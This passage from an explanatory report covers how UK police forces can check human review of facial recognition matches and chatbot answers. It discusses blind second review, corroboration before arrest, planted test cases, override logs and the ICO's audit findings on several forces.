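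In a **blind second review**, the second reviewer receives the images without knowing what the first one decided, or even that there was a first reviewer. In a separate 2011 study, Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Five examiners made six false matches, and no two made the same one. A blind second examination would therefore have caught all six, as well as most of the missed matches.

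Face reviewers may not do as well, because they make far more errors and the same lookalike can fool both reviewers. A force that uses blind review also needs to send the second reviewer some matches that the first rejected. Otherwise, the second reviewer will soon work out what the first one decided.

### Looking for evidence elsewhere

**Corroboration before action.** Independent evidence can make it much clearer whether a lead is right, even when each piece is imperfect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 25% of the leads from a face search name the right person. Police check each suspect's phone and bank records and find activity near the crime for 80% of the guilty suspects and 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 leads, that would be 200 guilty and about 38 innocent suspects, so a suspect with such activity would be guilty about 84% of the time. A suspect without it would be guilty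 only about 7% of the time. In the earlier line-up example, a witness's choice after a face search raised the same 25% to only 33%.

The check is less useful if the suspect lives near the scene, because an innocent neighbour's phone would also be there. Police would then need more specific evidence, such as the stolen goods.

No trial has compared arrests with and without a corroboration rule. The evidence for such a rule comes from past wrongful arrests that an alibi check could have prevented. A written rule isn't enough, because most of the departments that the Washington Post found making uncorroborated arrests already had one. A rule may work better if someone outside the investigation, such as a prosecutor, has to see the independent evidence before the arrest. Detroit's settlement requires its condition to be met before the line-up, when the detective is less likely to feel sure of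 the suspect.

To check a chatbot's answer, an analyst can find the original document or ask the person who was there. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to study the page and were often misled by polished writing. The fact-checkers soon left the page, looked for information about it elsewhere, and reached better conclusions in less time.

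The study fits the West Midlands case, where The Sunday Times exposed the errors by asking the Dutch police, although it didn't involve police or chatbots. A link in a chatbot's answer is not enough. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the citations from four AI search engines didn't fully support the sentences they accompanied. Newer systems may do better, but an officer still has to open the link and read the passage.

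UK police already grade intelligence by how reliable the source is and how the source knows the information. A force could apply this system to chatbots by grading only the document or witness the answer relies on, not the answer itself. An answer with no such source would then never reach a briefing.

### Finding out whether reviewers catch mistakes

A force can test an operator by secretly adding a case to which it knows the answer, such as a photograph of a volunteer who isn't in the custody database. Every candidate the software returns is then wrong, and the force can see whether the operator rejects them all. A supervisor must withdraw the case before it reaches a detective, or the test could cause a wrongful arrest.

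Such tests would also give reviewers practice at finding rare errors. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans partly for this reason. Reviewers of very accurate police software face a similar problem because few of its outputs are wrong.

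The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, runs blind tests of its fingerprint examiners by adding mock cases to their normal work. Over about two and a half years, it added 144 cases containing 376 prints. The examiners made no false matches, though they did make other kinds of error. This shows that blind testing is practical in police work, but not that it makes examiners more accurate.

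No UK force has published results from such a test for its face-search operators. About 80 planted searches would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 30% to within 10 percentage points. With only 30 searches, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10% even if the operators made no errors.

**Logging overrides with outcomes.** A log should record the tool's output, the reviewer's decision and reason, and what police later learned. It must include outputs the reviewer accepted, or it can't show which errors the reviewer missed. Researchers used records like these to show that the Allegheny screeners corrected many wrong scores and that most of the bail judges overrode badly. A police force could use its own log to decide which analysts should be allowed to override the tool.

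There is no good evidence that keeping a log by itself improves decisions. It could make them worse if staff have to write a justification only when they disagree with the tool, because agreeing would then be less work. Asking for a short reason whether they agree or disagree would remove that incentive. Green includes supervisor approval for overrides, as in Allegheny County, among the rules that researchers still need to evaluate.

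### Do police follow the rules?

An early assessment, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), found that the UK police deployments of facial recognition it examined did not ensure a reliable human in the loop. The best recent evidence comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026.

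The ICO's first audit of police facial recognition, covering the South Wales and Gwent forces in 2025, found that trained staff oversaw the technology, according to Computer Weekly. The ICO had completed five audits by August 2026, and its *Facial recognition in policing* describes the results as mixed. Forces generally had a documented lawful basis, but the ICO wanted urgent improvements in senior oversight, training, record-keeping and checks on accuracy and bias. It made 107 recommendations, of which forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

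Compliance was generally better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, where operators have to choose between lookalikes. Biometric Update reports that Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for its retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined staff roles. Without defined roles, it is unclear who is responsible for rejecting a wrong match.

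Some forces acted on problems themselves. Essex Police identified possible accuracy and bias risks, then paused its live deployments before the auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The regulator also says that all forces should routinely test for discriminatory outcomes.

The Metropolitan Police, which uses facial recognition more publicly than any other UK force, came last in the results reported in Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

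| Metropolitan Police audit | Live | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 11 | 18 |
| Of these, urgent | 0 | 3 |
| Overall rating | "Reasonable" | "Reasonable" |

The force did not refresh its training for live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it. For retrospective facial recognition, the auditors wrote that the data protection officer "appears to be detached from the oversight and management". Staff said they search the national database only if the force's own system finds no match, but the force had not documented this process adequately. The order matters because, when the offender is in neither database, each additional search is another chance of returning a lookalike.

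Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, points out in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that much of what the regulator asked for is already a legal requirement. New legal duties may therefore achieve little unless someone checks compliance. The government plans to include a law on police facial recognition in its Police Reform Bill.

The audits probably give a somewhat favourable picture, because the forces agreed to take part. They also focus more on data protection than on the quality of human judgement. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations, which can reveal that a force has no training records, but not that a trained operator accepts three lookalikes in ten. A force could therefore follow every audit recommendation and still not know how often its reviewers are wrong. The inspectorate's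 visits in 2026 examined practice closer to the point of arrest, and found investigators who didn't know that they had to corroborate a match.
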